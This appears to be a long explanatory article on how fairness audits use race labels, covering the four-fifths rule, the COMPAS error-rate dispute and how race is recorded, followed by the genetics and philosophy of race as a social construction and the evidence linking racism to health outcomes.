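# Race Labels in AI Fairness Audits: Socially Constructed Categories with Real Consequences

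## What does a fairness audit do with a race label?

A fairness audit tests whether a system's outcomes or errors differ between groups of people. The system might rank job applicants, score defendants on how likely they are to be arrested again, or predict which patients will fall ill. The groups might be men and women or age bands, but in the United States they are very often races. Companies audit their own software, and regulators audit companies. In the best-known case, a news organisation audited a tool that a Florida county used on people awaiting trial.

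An auditor usually works from a table with one row per person. One column holds the system's output, such as a score or a yes-or-no decision. Another may hold what happened later. A third holds the race label, which is the value somebody entered for that person's race. The permitted values come from a category scheme, which is a list of racial categories with rules for assigning people to them. The auditor groups the rows by label, calculates the same statistic for each group and compares the results. This procedure is called disaggregated evaluation. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers commonly read a difference between groups as evidence of unfairness.

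The auditor needs the labels even when the system doesn't use them. A tool that takes no account of race can still treat racial groups differently, because other inputs, such as an address or an arrest history, correlate with race. Andrus and Villeneuve point out in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that most fairness techniques require demographic data that organisations largely lack. Privacy law, cost and the fear of legal liability discourage companies from collecting it. Organisations that have labels got them by asking people to pick from a list, having someone else look and decide, or making a statistical guess from other data.

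### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest comparison needs only decisions and labels:

selection rate = people selected ÷ people considered

Suppose an employer runs a screening tool on 600 applicants. Of 400 White applicants the tool selects 160, or 40%. Of 200 Black applicants it selects 60, or 30%. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

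impact ratio = 30% ÷ 40% = 0.75

A ratio of 1 would mean equal selection rates, which computer scientists call demographic parity. US employment regulators have long used a looser standard, the four-fifths rule. It comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which appear in the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024). Under the rule, federal enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially worse outcome for one group. The employer in the example has a ratio of 0.75, which is below that threshold.

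Selecting 64 Black applicants instead of 60 would raise their selection rate to 32% and the ratio to exactly 0.80. Under the guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. If selection were unrelated to the label, a gap of at least ten percentage points would arise by chance only about 2% of the time in this example. If the employer had instead selected 16 of 40 White applicants and 6 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio would still be 0.75, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about half the time. A ratio above 0.80 may still amount to adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying.

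A low ratio also does not settle the legal question. Under the guidelines, an employer can defend a procedure that has an adverse impact by validating it, which broadly means showing that it predicts or reflects job performance. Software versions of the rule tend to omit this defense. Disparate impact is the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful for its unequal effects, whatever the intent. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object that computer scientists turned one part of this doctrine into a "disparate impact metric", which popular fairness toolkits then adopted.

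The rule's official standing is now in doubt. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment title of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its own rules. In July the National Law Review reported that the commission had projected in its agenda a final rescission in November 2026, effective in January 2027. By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Employers still have reason to calculate the ratio. Maurer (2026) reports in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* that experts advise employers not to take the federal change as permission to abandon adverse-impact analysis.

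### Error rates and calibration

A selection rate takes no account of whether the decisions were right. To ask that, the auditor needs the later outcome as well, and the standard illustration is COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in 2016, used scores from Broward County, Florida. The journalists counted any score above "low" (5 or more) as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. For the two largest groups the counts came out like this:

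| Race label | No new arrest, low score | No new arrest, higher score | New arrest, low score | New arrest, higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 990 | 805 | 532 | 1,369 |
| White | 1,139 | 349 | 461 | 505 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool had nonetheless marked as higher risk:

false positive rate = false alarms ÷ everyone who had no new arrest

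For Black defendants that is 805 ÷ 1,795, or 45%. For White defendants it is 349 ÷ 1,488, or 23%. The false negative rate covers the opposite mistake:

false negative rate = missed cases ÷ everyone who had a new arrest

Here the figures are 532 ÷ 1,901, or 28%, for Black defendants and 461 ÷ 966, or 48%, for White defendants. The tool's mistakes were more often too harsh for Black defendants and too lenient for White defendants. COMPAS therefore did not satisfy equalised odds, which requires both error rates to be equal across groups.

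Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, reanalysed the data and defended its product on other grounds. Its case rested on predictive parity, which starts from the score and looks forward. Of the people whom the tool marked as higher risk, how many did the police arrest again? The answer was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants, which is fairly close. Calibration extends the same idea to every level of the score. Write Y = 1 for a new arrest, R for the score and A for the race label. A score is then equally calibrated across groups if, at each value r,

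P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = Black) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = White)

A score of 7 should correspond to the same risk regardless of race. If the score is a probability, full calibration also requires that 70% of the people scored at 0.7 go on to have the outcome. COMPAS nearly met the first requirement, but ProPublica found somewhat higher rates of new arrests among Black defendants in every risk category.

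Both sides had their arithmetic right. The measures pull apart because the groups had different rates of new arrests to begin with: 51% for Black defendants in the table and 39% for White defendants. A little algebra shows why that matters. Take the people in a group who had a new arrest and multiply by one minus the false negative rate; that gives the correct alarms. Each correct alarm brings with it a certain number of false ones, and the predictive value fixes how many. Divide the false alarms by the number of people with no new arrest, and the result is

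false positive rate = (new arrest ÷ no new arrest) × ((1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value) × (1 − false negative rate)

The first term was 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for White defendants. If the tool had given both groups a predictive value of 61% and a false negative rate of 37%, the false positive rates would still have been 43% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants. When two groups have unequal starting rates, a tool can be equal on all three measures only if it never raises a false alarm or catches nobody.

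Pfohl and colleagues call equal performance an unreliable measure of fairness. Where social conditions have made one group sicker than another, even the best possible predictor of illness will usually have different error rates for the two, and forcing the rates to match can make predictions worse for some people. Biased data create a separate problem. If the selection of people into the data was skewed, a model can look accurate in every group and still perform poorly in the population it is meant for, and the auditor can't detect this from the data without knowing how the skew arose. The COMPAS outcome column raises this concern because an arrest depends on the police as well as on the person arrested. ProPublica quotes Canadian researchers who suggested in 2013 that bias in the justice system may distort the measurement of "true" recidivism.

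An auditor can respond by choosing one measure as a target or by reporting several side by side. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes group fairness criteria, which researchers often treat as ideals for a system to meet, from disaggregated analysis, which is descriptive. With either approach, the results depend on the third column of the table.

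### The label is a measurement too

Every formula above counts people within a label, so moving one person to another label changes a numerator or a denominator, usually both. Yet the long argument over COMPAS was almost entirely about which formula to use, and hardly anyone asked how the defendants got their race labels.

ProPublica took its race labels from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, which identified people as Black, White, Hispanic, Asian or Native American and marked a further 343 as Other. Hanna and colleagues observe that this is nearly the US census scheme, except that it had no category for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders and treated Hispanic as a race. The census of the time treated Hispanic as an ethnicity and asked about it separately, so a person who would have been both White and Hispanic on a census form could be only one of them in the county's records.

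Nobody in the dispute seems to have known who decided each person's race label. Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists, told Hanna and colleagues in 2019 that he did not know how the county had classified individuals. Depending on the place, the race in a police record may come from the person's own answer, another state record, or the judgement of whoever filled in the form. Pamela Oliver, a sociologist who studies imprisonment in Wisconsin, told the same researchers that one person's recorded race can change between records within a single jurisdiction.

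ProPublica joined risk scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. Because it worried about false matches, it checked a random sample of 400 and published the error rate, 3.75%. For race, it only named the source of the labels. The boundary between White and Hispanic could well have mattered, because in ProPublica's regression, which adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests, the odds of a higher score were about a third lower for defendants labeled Hispanic than for those labeled White. A clerk who recorded some Hispanic defendants as White would have changed the make-up of the group to which the journalists compared everyone else.

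None of this overturns the finding. A gap of 45% against 23% is large, and random labelling errors tend to make the measured gap between two groups too small. Systematic errors are more troubling. If an officer's idea of a person's race depended partly on that person's record, the label would already contain some of what the audit was meant to detect, and this could bias the result in either direction. An auditor cannot tell which kind of error is present without knowing how the county assigned its labels.

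Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, concluded that the process behind racial statistics deserves the same rigour and scepticism as the algorithm. They also argued that racial bias is far more likely to enter through human judgements in producing and interpreting data than through the model. The Broward records cannot establish this strong claim, since the county's procedure remains unknown. Fairness researchers adopted the Broward dataset as a benchmark, a standard dataset for testing new methods, so those tests relied on the sheriff's categories as well as the scores. Criminal Justice Datasheets' *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)* records criticism that this use of the dataset lacks context.

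The COMPAS debate passed over the operationalisation of race, which means turning the abstract concept into something measurable. Race needs this step as much as "risk" or "merit" does, and may need it more, because social scientists widely regard race as a social construction, a way of sorting people that human practices and institutions produced and could have produced differently. Race labels can still reveal harm, even if an auditor considers them arbitrary. Without them, nobody would have seen that, among defendants with no new arrest, false alarms were nearly twice as common for Black defendants as for White defendants. An audit therefore has to decide how to treat categories that people made but that track real harm, and what to record about them.

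## What does it mean to say that race is socially constructed?

Scientists who call race a social construction mean that people drew the lines between races, and that these lines don't follow any natural division of the human species. They don't mean that all humans are genetically alike or, as the phrase can easily suggest, that race makes no difference to anyone's life.

In *AABA Statement on Race & Racism*, Ackermann, Athreya and colleagues (2019) set out the position of the American Association of Biological Anthropologists, the professional body for scientists who study how human bodies vary. They wrote that race "does not provide an accurate representation of human biological variation" and that humans do not divide into distinct continental types. They also called race "very real" as a way of structuring societies, and said it affects health through racism. The association's executive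 committee accepted the statement unanimously.

Geneticists got similar advice four years later. In the National Academies' *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research* (2023), a committee of 17 specialists called race "a socially constructed designation" and a misleading substitute for genetic differences between populations. Its first recommendation was that researchers not use race as a proxy for human genetic variation, even when people identify their own race.

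Both groups also claimed that Europeans developed the idea of race alongside colonialism and slavery. Historians disagree about when the idea arose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Race* entry, Geraldine Heng finds a concept of race in the treatment of Jews in thirteenth-century England, while Adam Hochman traces it to Spanish "blood purity" statutes of 1449, which set Jewish converts apart from other Christians. A classification could have an ugly history and still be accurate, so the case against race as biology has to rest on the genetic evidence.

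### How much genetic variation lies between races?

Any two human genomes differ at about one site in a thousand, or about three million sites, while two chimpanzee genomes differ at about three in a thousand. The question for race is how much of the human variation lies between racial groups and how much lies within them.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin calculated an answer in 1972, by his own account mostly on a long bus trip. *Diversity and its causes* records that he had data on 17 blood groups and enzymes, and that he sorted the world's populations into seven "races". For each genetic site he measured diversity with a formula from information theory:

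H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the frequency of each variant at the site. H is 0 if everyone carries the same variant, and 1 if two variants are equally common. Lewontin calculated H for the whole species, then the average H within races and within single populations, and compared them.

Suppose 65% of gene copies in one group carry variant A, against 35% in another group of the same size. Across both groups the frequency is 50%, so diversity, H, is 1. Inside each group H is about 0.93. Even with a gap of 30 percentage points, then, about 93% of the diversity is within the groups, and knowing which group a person belongs to removes only about 7% of the uncertainty over which variant a gene copy carries.

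Lewontin's real averages were similar. He found 85.4% of diversity within populations, 8.3% between populations of the same race and 6.3% between races. *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity* (Novembre, 2022) reviewed half a century of attempts to check the result. Barbujani and colleagues put the share within populations at 84.5%, and Li and colleagues put it at 89%. Rosenberg and colleagues, who used short repeated stretches of DNA, found 93% to 95%. The 6.3% figure is less certain. Barbujani's figure for differences between races was 12%, and Lewontin attributed the discrepancy to "how you decide who goes in what race".

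Skin colour is the main exception. One estimate that Novembre cites puts 91% of its variation between populations. This helps to explain why the genetic result surprises people. The people who devised racial schemes based them on a trait that varies unusually sharply by region, and it is natural to assume that other physical traits follow the same pattern. Lewontin recognised that anyone who uses the same trait both to sort people into groups and to measure the distance between the groups will overestimate that distance.

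Even skin colour changes gradually with geography, and Ackermann and colleagues note that more than 37 places in the genome contribute to it. Most other genetic variants also change gradually. Oceans and mountains produce slightly bigger changes, but the National Academies committee found that these barriers do not match racial groupings. Our species is young, and its members never stopped mixing. Modern humans arose in Africa about 300,000 years ago and spread to most of the rest of the world within the past 100,000 years. Those who left carried a sample of the variation already in Africa, so the variants found elsewhere are largely a subset of the African ones. A scheme that puts most Africans into one category and divides everyone else among several therefore poorly reflects how human genetic diversity is distributed.

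### What can genetic clustering show?

Lewontin concluded that racial classification had "virtually no genetic or taxonomic significance". In 2003 the geneticist Anthony Edwards called this reasoning "Lewontin's fallacy". He objected that Lewontin had looked at one genetic site at a time, whereas small differences at many sites add up.

In the made-up groups above, guessing a person's group from one gene copy, by choosing the group in which that variant is more common, will be wrong 35% of the time. With 25 independent sites that have the same 65–35 split, choosing the group in which most of the person's variants are more common will be wrong about 6% of the time. With 101 sites, the error rate falls to about 0.1%, even though 93% of the diversity at each site is within the groups.

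Novembre therefore sees no contradiction between Lewontin and Edwards, because they addressed different questions. Lewontin found that a person's race label provides very little information about a typical site in their genome, while Edwards argued that many sites combined can often identify the population a person comes from. Witherspoon and colleagues tested this by measuring how often two people from different populations are genetically more alike than two people from the same one. This happened about 20% of the time with 100 sites and never with many thousands.

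Rosenberg and colleagues showed in 2002 that software could sort people into clusters using only their DNA. Such programs typically assume that discrete populations exist, each with its own variant frequencies, and then estimate how much of each person's genome comes from each population. The researcher has to choose how many clusters to look for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, choosing four yields European, Asian, African and Native American clusters, but choosing two leaves only the African and Native American ones. The result also depends on whose DNA is in the sample. Researchers then name the clusters after places or ethnic groups, which the software does not use to form them.

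Being able to sort people into groups by their genes also doesn't prove that those groups are races. In 1976 Spielman and Smouse used several genetic sites to assign people in the Amazon to their villages, or to clusters of villages, better than chance would allow, but nobody concluded that the villages were races. With enough data, almost any two populations can be told apart. The National Academies committee made the same point about larger groups. If the world's population is divided into two, three or twenty "races", average differences will appear between them, but those differences don't show that the boundaries existed beforehand.

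Lewontin's result is also limited because it describes the typical genetic site. He accepted that it could not rule out an atypical gene that varied between populations and affected behaviour, though he saw no reason to think one existed. Novembre reports that many population geneticists expect any such differences in behavioural traits to be negligible, while others think differences of some kind probably exist. Neither view, if correct, would make races sharply bounded natural groups.

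### Race, ethnicity and genetic ancestry

People use "race" to mean several different things. The National Academies committee defined it as a system for classifying and ranking people according to beliefs about their shared ancestry and innate biological similarity. Ethnicity also involves claims of common descent, but people base these mainly on culture, such as language, religion and food. One racial category can cover many ethnicities. For example, Americans labeled Black may be Igbo, Haitian or African American.

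Genetic ancestry describes the paths by which a person inherited DNA from earlier generations. It differs from a family tree because most of a person's remote ancestors passed on no DNA to them. It is also meaningful only relative to a particular time. People whose families have long lived in Europe trace much of their genetic ancestry to people who lived in central Asia and the Middle East 8,000 years ago, and everyone's genetic ancestry traces to Africa if we go back far enough. Phrases such as "European ancestry" leave the period unstated, though it is often the time just before European colonial expansion. Laboratories observe genetic similarity and infer ancestry from it.

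A person's race, ethnicity and ancestry can fail to correspond. Hispanic Americans, whom the older census scheme counted as an ethnicity, have varying mixtures of African, European and Indigenous American ancestry, yet other Americans often treat them as a race. This is an example of racialisation, the process by which people come to be treated as members of a race. A race label in an audit is therefore weak evidence about a person's DNA, though it may still be good evidence about how other people treat them.

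### Is race more like money or like witchcraft?

Something can be both a human invention and real, as money is. A twenty-dollar bill has value because people accept it as payment, not because of what it is made of. They accept it partly because banks, courts and tax offices do. Yet a person without money can go hungry whatever they believe about currency, and people can't make their own bills worth more by deciding that they are. People can also be wrong about money, as when they accept a forged bill.

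Race can work in the same way. The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois wrote in 1923 that "the black man is a person who must ride 'Jim Crow' in Georgia", meaning in the segregated railway carriage. His definition doesn't mention biology, and the railway would have enforced it even against a passenger who rejected the idea of race.

People can keep spending money even when they all know it is a convention, whereas race has usually drawn its authority from the belief that it is natural. In this respect, race looks more like witchcraft. Courts executed people as witches, even though there were no witches. Kalewold (2024) writes in *Metaphysics of Race* that, if the sceptical view is right, the term "race" is scarcely more accurate than "witch" or "werewolf".

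In the 1990s, Kwame Anthony Appiah and Naomi Zack took the sceptical view that races do not exist. They argued that the word "race" has historically meant a distinct group whose members alone share biologically important traits. Only a group that had married within itself for a very long time could fit that description. Appiah suggested the Amish and Zack suggested Irish Protestants, but nobody counts either group as a race. The groups that the census does count, such as White or Asian Americans, don't fit, so the word does not refer to the people it is supposed to describe. Zack also considered each possible physical foundation for race (essences, geography, visible traits, genes and family descent) and argued that all of them fail. Appiah later accepted that racial labels create real social identities when people apply them to others, adopt them for themselves and treat one another accordingly,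 but he still denied that races are real.

Constructivists agree that races are not biological categories, but they argue that "race" still refers to the groups into which a society sorts people. The philosopher Ron Mallon divides constructivists by what they think makes someone a member of a race. Thin constructivists say membership depends on ancestry and on superficial features such as skin tone and hair. Interactive constructivists add that being labelled causes people to share certain experiences, such as trouble getting a taxi in New York. Institutional constructivists say race depends on the rules and practices of a particular society, so a person who is Black in the United States might well not be Black in Brazil.

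These views differ on hard cases. For example, everyone might take a woman to be White even though she has one Black great-grandparent and lives under a law that counts anyone with a Black ancestor as Black. Thin constructivism has no easy answer, because her ancestry and her appearance suggest different races. An interactive constructivist would hesitate to call her Black, since she has not had the experiences that come with the label. An institutional constructivist could say that the law makes her Black, and that she would stop being Black if she moved to a country with different rules.

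Sally Haslanger defines race partly in terms of inequality. On her account, a group is a race if others observe or imagine its members to have bodily features that indicate ancestry in a certain region, if those features mark them for a subordinate or privileged position, and if this helps to keep them there. Races would therefore disappear in a society without racial hierarchy, which makes "racial equality" close to a contradiction in terms. Chike Jeffers accepts that unequal power created races but argues that they have since also become cultural groups, with ways of life that their members value and that could survive equality, so he can treat racial equality as a goal.

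Joshua Glasgow offers a different argument against constructivism. He asks us to suppose that every social practice connected with race vanished overnight. People would look the same, and he thinks we would still say that they had races. If so, race can't be a social fact. Glasgow concludes that races are simply large groups that differ in visible traits, a category that matters to neither biology nor social theory. The argument depends on sharing his intuition about the case, and Haslanger's account implies that people would no longer have races.

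### Does discrimination prove that races exist?

Many constructivists, including Haslanger, argue that race exists by appealing to what it explains. If an employer turns a man away because he is Black, then his being Black had an effect, and things that have effects exist. Singh and Wodak (2023), in *Does Race Best Explain Racial Discrimination?*, reply with two versions of a case. An employer sees the name Jamal on an application, assumes that the applicant is Black and rejects him. Jamal is Black in the first version and White in the second. His actual race can't explain the rejection in the second version, because the employer was wrong about it. The employer's belief explains it instead. The employer did the same thing for the same reason in the first version, so the belief seems to be enough to explain that rejection too.

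Nathanial Burrage sued FedEx Freight over anti-Mexican harassment by colleagues who wrongly thought he was Mexican. A federal court in Ohio sided with the company, ruling that the law did not cover people wrongly perceived to have a certain national origin. Singh and Wodak think it implausible that such victims have not suffered discrimination.

They claim to have shown only that discrimination is a poor argument for the reality of races, not that races are unreal. Haslanger's partial answer allows that false beliefs about racial groups may explain how racial hierarchies began, though she doubts even that. She finds it implausible that such beliefs best explain continuing injustice, including segregation and economic inequality. Her reply seems stronger for neighbourhoods and inherited wealth than for discrimination in job applications.

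### Could races still be biological in a weaker sense?

A few philosophers defend a modest biological notion of race, but none of them revives what Mallon calls racial naturalism, the old theory that each race has an inherited essence, shared by all its members and no one else, that explains their character and culture. They point out that biologists use other categories that have no essences. Philip Kitcher observes that no single genetic feature separates one species of mosquito from another, so requiring sharp boundaries would rule out species as well as races.

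Michael Hardimon defines "minimalist" races as groups whose visible differences correspond to where their ancestors lived. He intends the concept to imply nothing about intelligence, morals or rank, and he keeps a separate term, "socialrace", for the groups that racist societies create. Quayshawn Spencer goes further, counting something as biologically real if it is used in successful biology. He argues that population geneticists have identified five "human continental populations" that match the US government's racial categories, but allows that this is only one of several things Americans mean by race.

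The objection to Spencer is that a scientist who asked for a different number of clusters in the clustering studies would have found different "races". Population naturalists answer that biologists also choose where to draw the boundaries between species, and that usefulness justifies the choice. Their best example comes from medicine. Ian Hacking notes that an African American patient is more likely to find a matching bone marrow donor among African Americans than among White donors, which is a practical reason to recruit donors by race. The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts warns that racial categories in medicine lend support to the old biological hierarchy. Both could be right, since a category can be useful for finding donors and still be a crude summary of the genes that decide the match.

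### Should people keep using the categories?

Whether races exist and whether people should go on talking about them are separate questions. Eliminativism is the view that racial categories should no longer be used, and conservationism is the view that they should. Appiah and Zack originally went straight from scepticism to eliminativism, reasoning that a word that describes nothing should be dropped. Most constructivists are conservationists, because a society that hands out opportunities by race can hardly correct the results without mentioning race. Haslanger, also a constructivist, doubts that the categories should last. She accepts racial identities as a means of fighting injustice now but worries about embracing them long term. Lionel McPherson would replace "race" with "socioancestry", a term for identities that form around visible continental ancestry, hoping to keep what is useful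 about "race" without the confusion.

Daniel Wodak proposes that the dispute should be about whether particular uses of racial words are wrong, whatever the words refer to. Positions then fall along a continuum instead of into two camps, according to how many ordinary uses a person opposes and how strongly. The National Academies committee would fall in the middle. It opposed using race as a stand-in for genetic variation but accepted that race may be useful in studies of health disparities, as a proxy for the experience of racism when nothing better is available. An auditor can similarly reject race as biology while still recording it to detect unequal treatment.

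### How firm is the agreement?

Scientists and philosophers firmly agree that humans do not come in discrete races with inherited essences. Even Spencer and Hardimon accept this. They agree much less about what races are. Adams and Pilloud (2022) surveyed biological anthropologists and noted that the discipline still had little agreement about what race means or how to use the concept. Official statements may also make scientific practice look more settled than it is. The National Academies committee acknowledged that many scientists still regard race as a biological category, or at least as a convenient proxy for one.

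Outside science, the claim has become a political issue in the United States. In the executive order *Restoring Truth and Sanity to American History*, issued on 27 March 2025, Trump (2025) accused the Smithsonian Institution of having come under a "divisive, race-centered ideology". One of his examples was a sculpture exhibition at the Smithsonian American Art Museum, which he said "promotes the view that race is not a biological reality but a social construct", quoting its statement that "Race is a human invention." The order gives no evidence against that view and does not say that race is biological.

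The columnist Jeff Jacoby, in *No, Mr. President, race is not a biological reality*, saw the 2025 order as a revival of race science. He also denied that the issue divides left from right, quoting Clarence Thomas, one of the Supreme Court's most conservative justices, who wrote in 2023 that "Race is a social construct". The federal government had long taken this position too. Directive 15, its standard for how agencies collect racial data, describes race as a social classification, not a biological one.

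## How does racism affect health if race is not a biological kind?

An invented classification can still affect people's bodies, because people act on it. Suppose landlords, employers and doctors treat a woman worse because they take her to be Black. She may end up with a flat beside a busy road, a more dangerous job or a late diagnosis, and these will damage her lungs and arteries whether or not race is a biological kind. If this happens to millions of people, racial groups will differ in blood test results, birth weights and life expectancy.

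Burnett-Bowie and Bachmann (2021), in *Racism*, report that life expectancy in Washington, DC, in 2016 was 17.2 years shorter for Black men than for White men, and 12.1 years shorter for Black women than for White women. Heart disease and cancer accounted for most of the difference, along with homicide among men. A gap alone doesn't establish its cause, so researchers have to trace the steps between the racial label and the illness before they can attribute the gap to racism. The evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

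### How does a social category get into the body?

The first route is unequal exposure. Structural racism is racism built into laws, policies and institutional routines, and it can continue without anyone intending harm. Poor schools limit the jobs people can get, low pay limits where they can live, and their neighbourhood determines much of what they breathe, eat and do. Burnett-Bowie and Bachmann note that tobacco companies advertise more in communities of colour, and that many of these communities lack green space or safe streets for exercise. Smoking and inactivity noted in a medical record therefore partly reflect these conditions, not just personal choice. Research cited in *Cumulative Lifespan Stress, Inflammation, and Racial Disparities in Mortality* (Spears, Gorelik and colleagues, 2026) found that US sources of fine-particle pollution also disproportionately affect people of colour.

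Unequal care can then make the resulting illnesses worse. Ben, Cormack and colleagues (2017), in *Racism and health service utilisation*, reviewed 70 studies with 250,850 participants. In the 19 studies of patients' experiences that they could combine, people who reported racism had roughly 65% lower odds of a good experience, which included trust in their care and satisfaction with it. This doesn't establish that they got worse treatment, though patients who distrust doctors may well put off seeing one. Software can also contribute to unequal care. Jain, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, mention a kidney formula that could restrict Black patients' access to transplants and an algorithm that wrongly treated low use of care as a sign of good health.

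Chronic stress is the most distinctive route from racism to poor health, because it could harm even someone with a good income and a good doctor. A threat makes the heart beat faster and releases stress hormones. This helps in an emergency, but if threats keep coming, the repeated response wears the body down. Researchers call the accumulated wear allostatic load and estimate it from several markers, such as blood pressure, blood sugar and inflammation. Public health researcher Arline Geronimus's "weathering" hypothesis holds that long exposure to racism and disadvantage makes people's bodies age early. A 2026 survey of the evidence on heart disease, the *CVD Environmental Health Disparities Tool*, concluded that discrimination appears to raise allostatic load, but recommended a full systematic review.

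Spears and colleagues tested part of this hypothesis in St Louis. They followed 505 Black and 1,049 White adults, with an average age of about 58 at the start. They asked participants about childhood abuse, traumatic events and discrimination, and later measured two markers of inflammation in their blood. By the end of 2023, 25.3% of the Black participants and 11.9% of the White participants had died, and the researchers estimated that Black participants' lifespans were about 6% shorter. Black participants had higher levels of both stress and inflammation, which together accounted for 49.3% of the difference in survival.

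That figure is easy to overinterpret. According to the study's coefficients, the full chain in the weathering hypothesis, from stress to inflammation to an earlier death, accounted for only about a tenth of the gap. The largest share, about a quarter, came from inflammation that the stress measure did not predict and that could have had many other causes, including existing illness. The stress measure also included income and education, so the study can't separate discrimination from poverty. Adjusting for income wouldn't solve this. If discrimination makes people poorer, the adjustment removes part of its harm from the estimate, but without the adjustment, the effects of poverty with other causes can be mistaken for effects of discrimination. Spears and colleagues say they have not established causation.

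Racism harms health most directly through violence. Racist attacks injure and kill people, and Paradies also counts avoidable contact with the police as a risk. The homicide gap in Washington is harder to interpret because it includes killings of every kind. Racism could contribute to it through segregation and lack of work, but we can't tell how much from the death figures alone.

All these routes can produce real biological differences between racial groups. A laboratory in St Louis that had only the blood samples and race labels could easily have mistaken the difference in inflammation for an inherited one. One way to check is to compare people who have the same label but have lived in different places. The University of California, San Francisco reported that US-born Black women in California had a 51% higher risk of preterm birth and a 52% higher risk of low birth weight than foreign-born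 Black women. Most of the immigrants (82%) came from Africa. If African ancestry were the cause, the women born in Africa should not have had such lower risks. But people who emigrate are often healthier than average, so the whole difference can't be attributed to growing up in the United States.

### What do surveys of discrimination find?

In most research on racism and health, people report how much discrimination they have experienced, and researchers compare the answers with their health. *Racism as a Determinant of Health* (Paradies, Ben and colleagues, 2015), the standard synthesis, combined 293 studies with 309,687 participants, mostly in the United States. It reports the association as a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. A negative value here means that people who reported more racism tended to have worse health.

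| Outcome | Studies | r |
|---|---|---|
| Poor mental health, overall | 227 | −0.23 |
| Post-traumatic stress | 16 | −0.34 |
| Depression | 109 | −0.21 |
| Physical health, overall | 50 | −0.09 |
| Overweight | 15 | −0.08 |
| Diabetes | 7 | −0.02 |
| Blood pressure and hypertension | 24 | 0.00 |
| Heart conditions | 8 | 0.00 |

Squaring r gives the share of the variation that two measures have in common. For mental health this is about 5%, which is modest but respectable for one cause among many. For physical health it is less than 1%, and for blood pressure it is zero. Earlier reviews found a more consistent link with blood pressure when portable monitors recorded it during people's ordinary day, so a single reading in a clinic may miss some of the effect.

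Even the mental health figure probably overstates the harm. Depressed people may notice or remember more slights, and studies usually rely on the same person to report both racism and symptoms. About 90% of the articles measured both at the same time. In the studies that followed people over time, the correlation between racism and mental health weakened from −0.22 to −0.16, and it was −0.11 when the two measurements were more than a year apart. Paradies and colleagues also had to use correlations that were not adjusted for income or any other factor, because the original studies had adjusted for such different factors.

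There were also signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results were more likely to be published. The team used a method that estimates how many studies are missing from the weaker side of the results and fills them in. For poor mental health, it added 47 estimated studies, which weakened the correlation from −0.23 to −0.18. The link remained after each of these checks, but it was smaller.

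The results for physical health give little support to the idea that personal encounters with racism explain why Black Americans die younger. Among African Americans, the correlation between reported racism and physical health was only −0.03, compared with −0.12 among Latinos. One possible reason is that people can report only the discrimination they notice. A tenant, for example, doesn't know about a flat the agent never showed her. These studies also mostly compare people who report more racism with people who report less, so they can't detect the effect of something that nearly everyone in a group has experienced. Paradies and colleagues deliberately left out segregation and other measures of structural racism, so their weak result isn't evidence for or against the effect of structural racism on health.

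*Self-reported experiences of interpersonal racial discrimination and maternal and neonatal health* (Adesunkanmi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a newer synthesis that focuses on pregnancy and uses adjusted results. It covers 63 studies with 1.47 million participants, and 58 of the studies are from the United States. Women who reported discrimination had about 2.2 times the odds of having a baby of low birth weight (under 2,500 grams), with a plausible range of about 1.5 to 3.4. Their odds of postpartum depression were 37% higher in studies that followed women over time and 82% higher in studies that surveyed them at a single point in time.

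Only the studies that asked about discrimination and preterm birth at the same time found a link between them. A mother whose baby came early may search her memory for a reason and so report more discrimination, which could produce a link even if discrimination had no effect. The review found no link between discrimination and high blood pressure or diabetes in pregnancy, and it rated most of the studies as having a moderate risk of bias.

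### What happened to births after sudden hostility?

Some researchers avoid the problem of self-reports by using birth certificates, which record nearly every baby's weight. They look for an event that suddenly made life more frightening for one group, then compare the group's births after the event with those from the same months a year earlier. This also controls for most of the group's long-standing disadvantages, including poverty.

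The attacks of 11 September 2001 were one such event. In the following weeks, people perceived as Arab faced more harassment, violence and discrimination at work. *Birth Outcomes for Arabic-named Women in California Before and After September 11* (Lauderdale, 2006) compared births in the six months after September 2001 with births in the same months a year earlier. The risk of a poor birth outcome rose significantly among women with Arabic names and in no other group examined. *Politically related stress and low birth weight infants* (Dallo et al., 2023) reports that low birth weight became 34% more common among these women. Lauderdale told the Philadelphia broadcaster WHYY that the risk was even higher if the baby also had an ethnically distinctive name.

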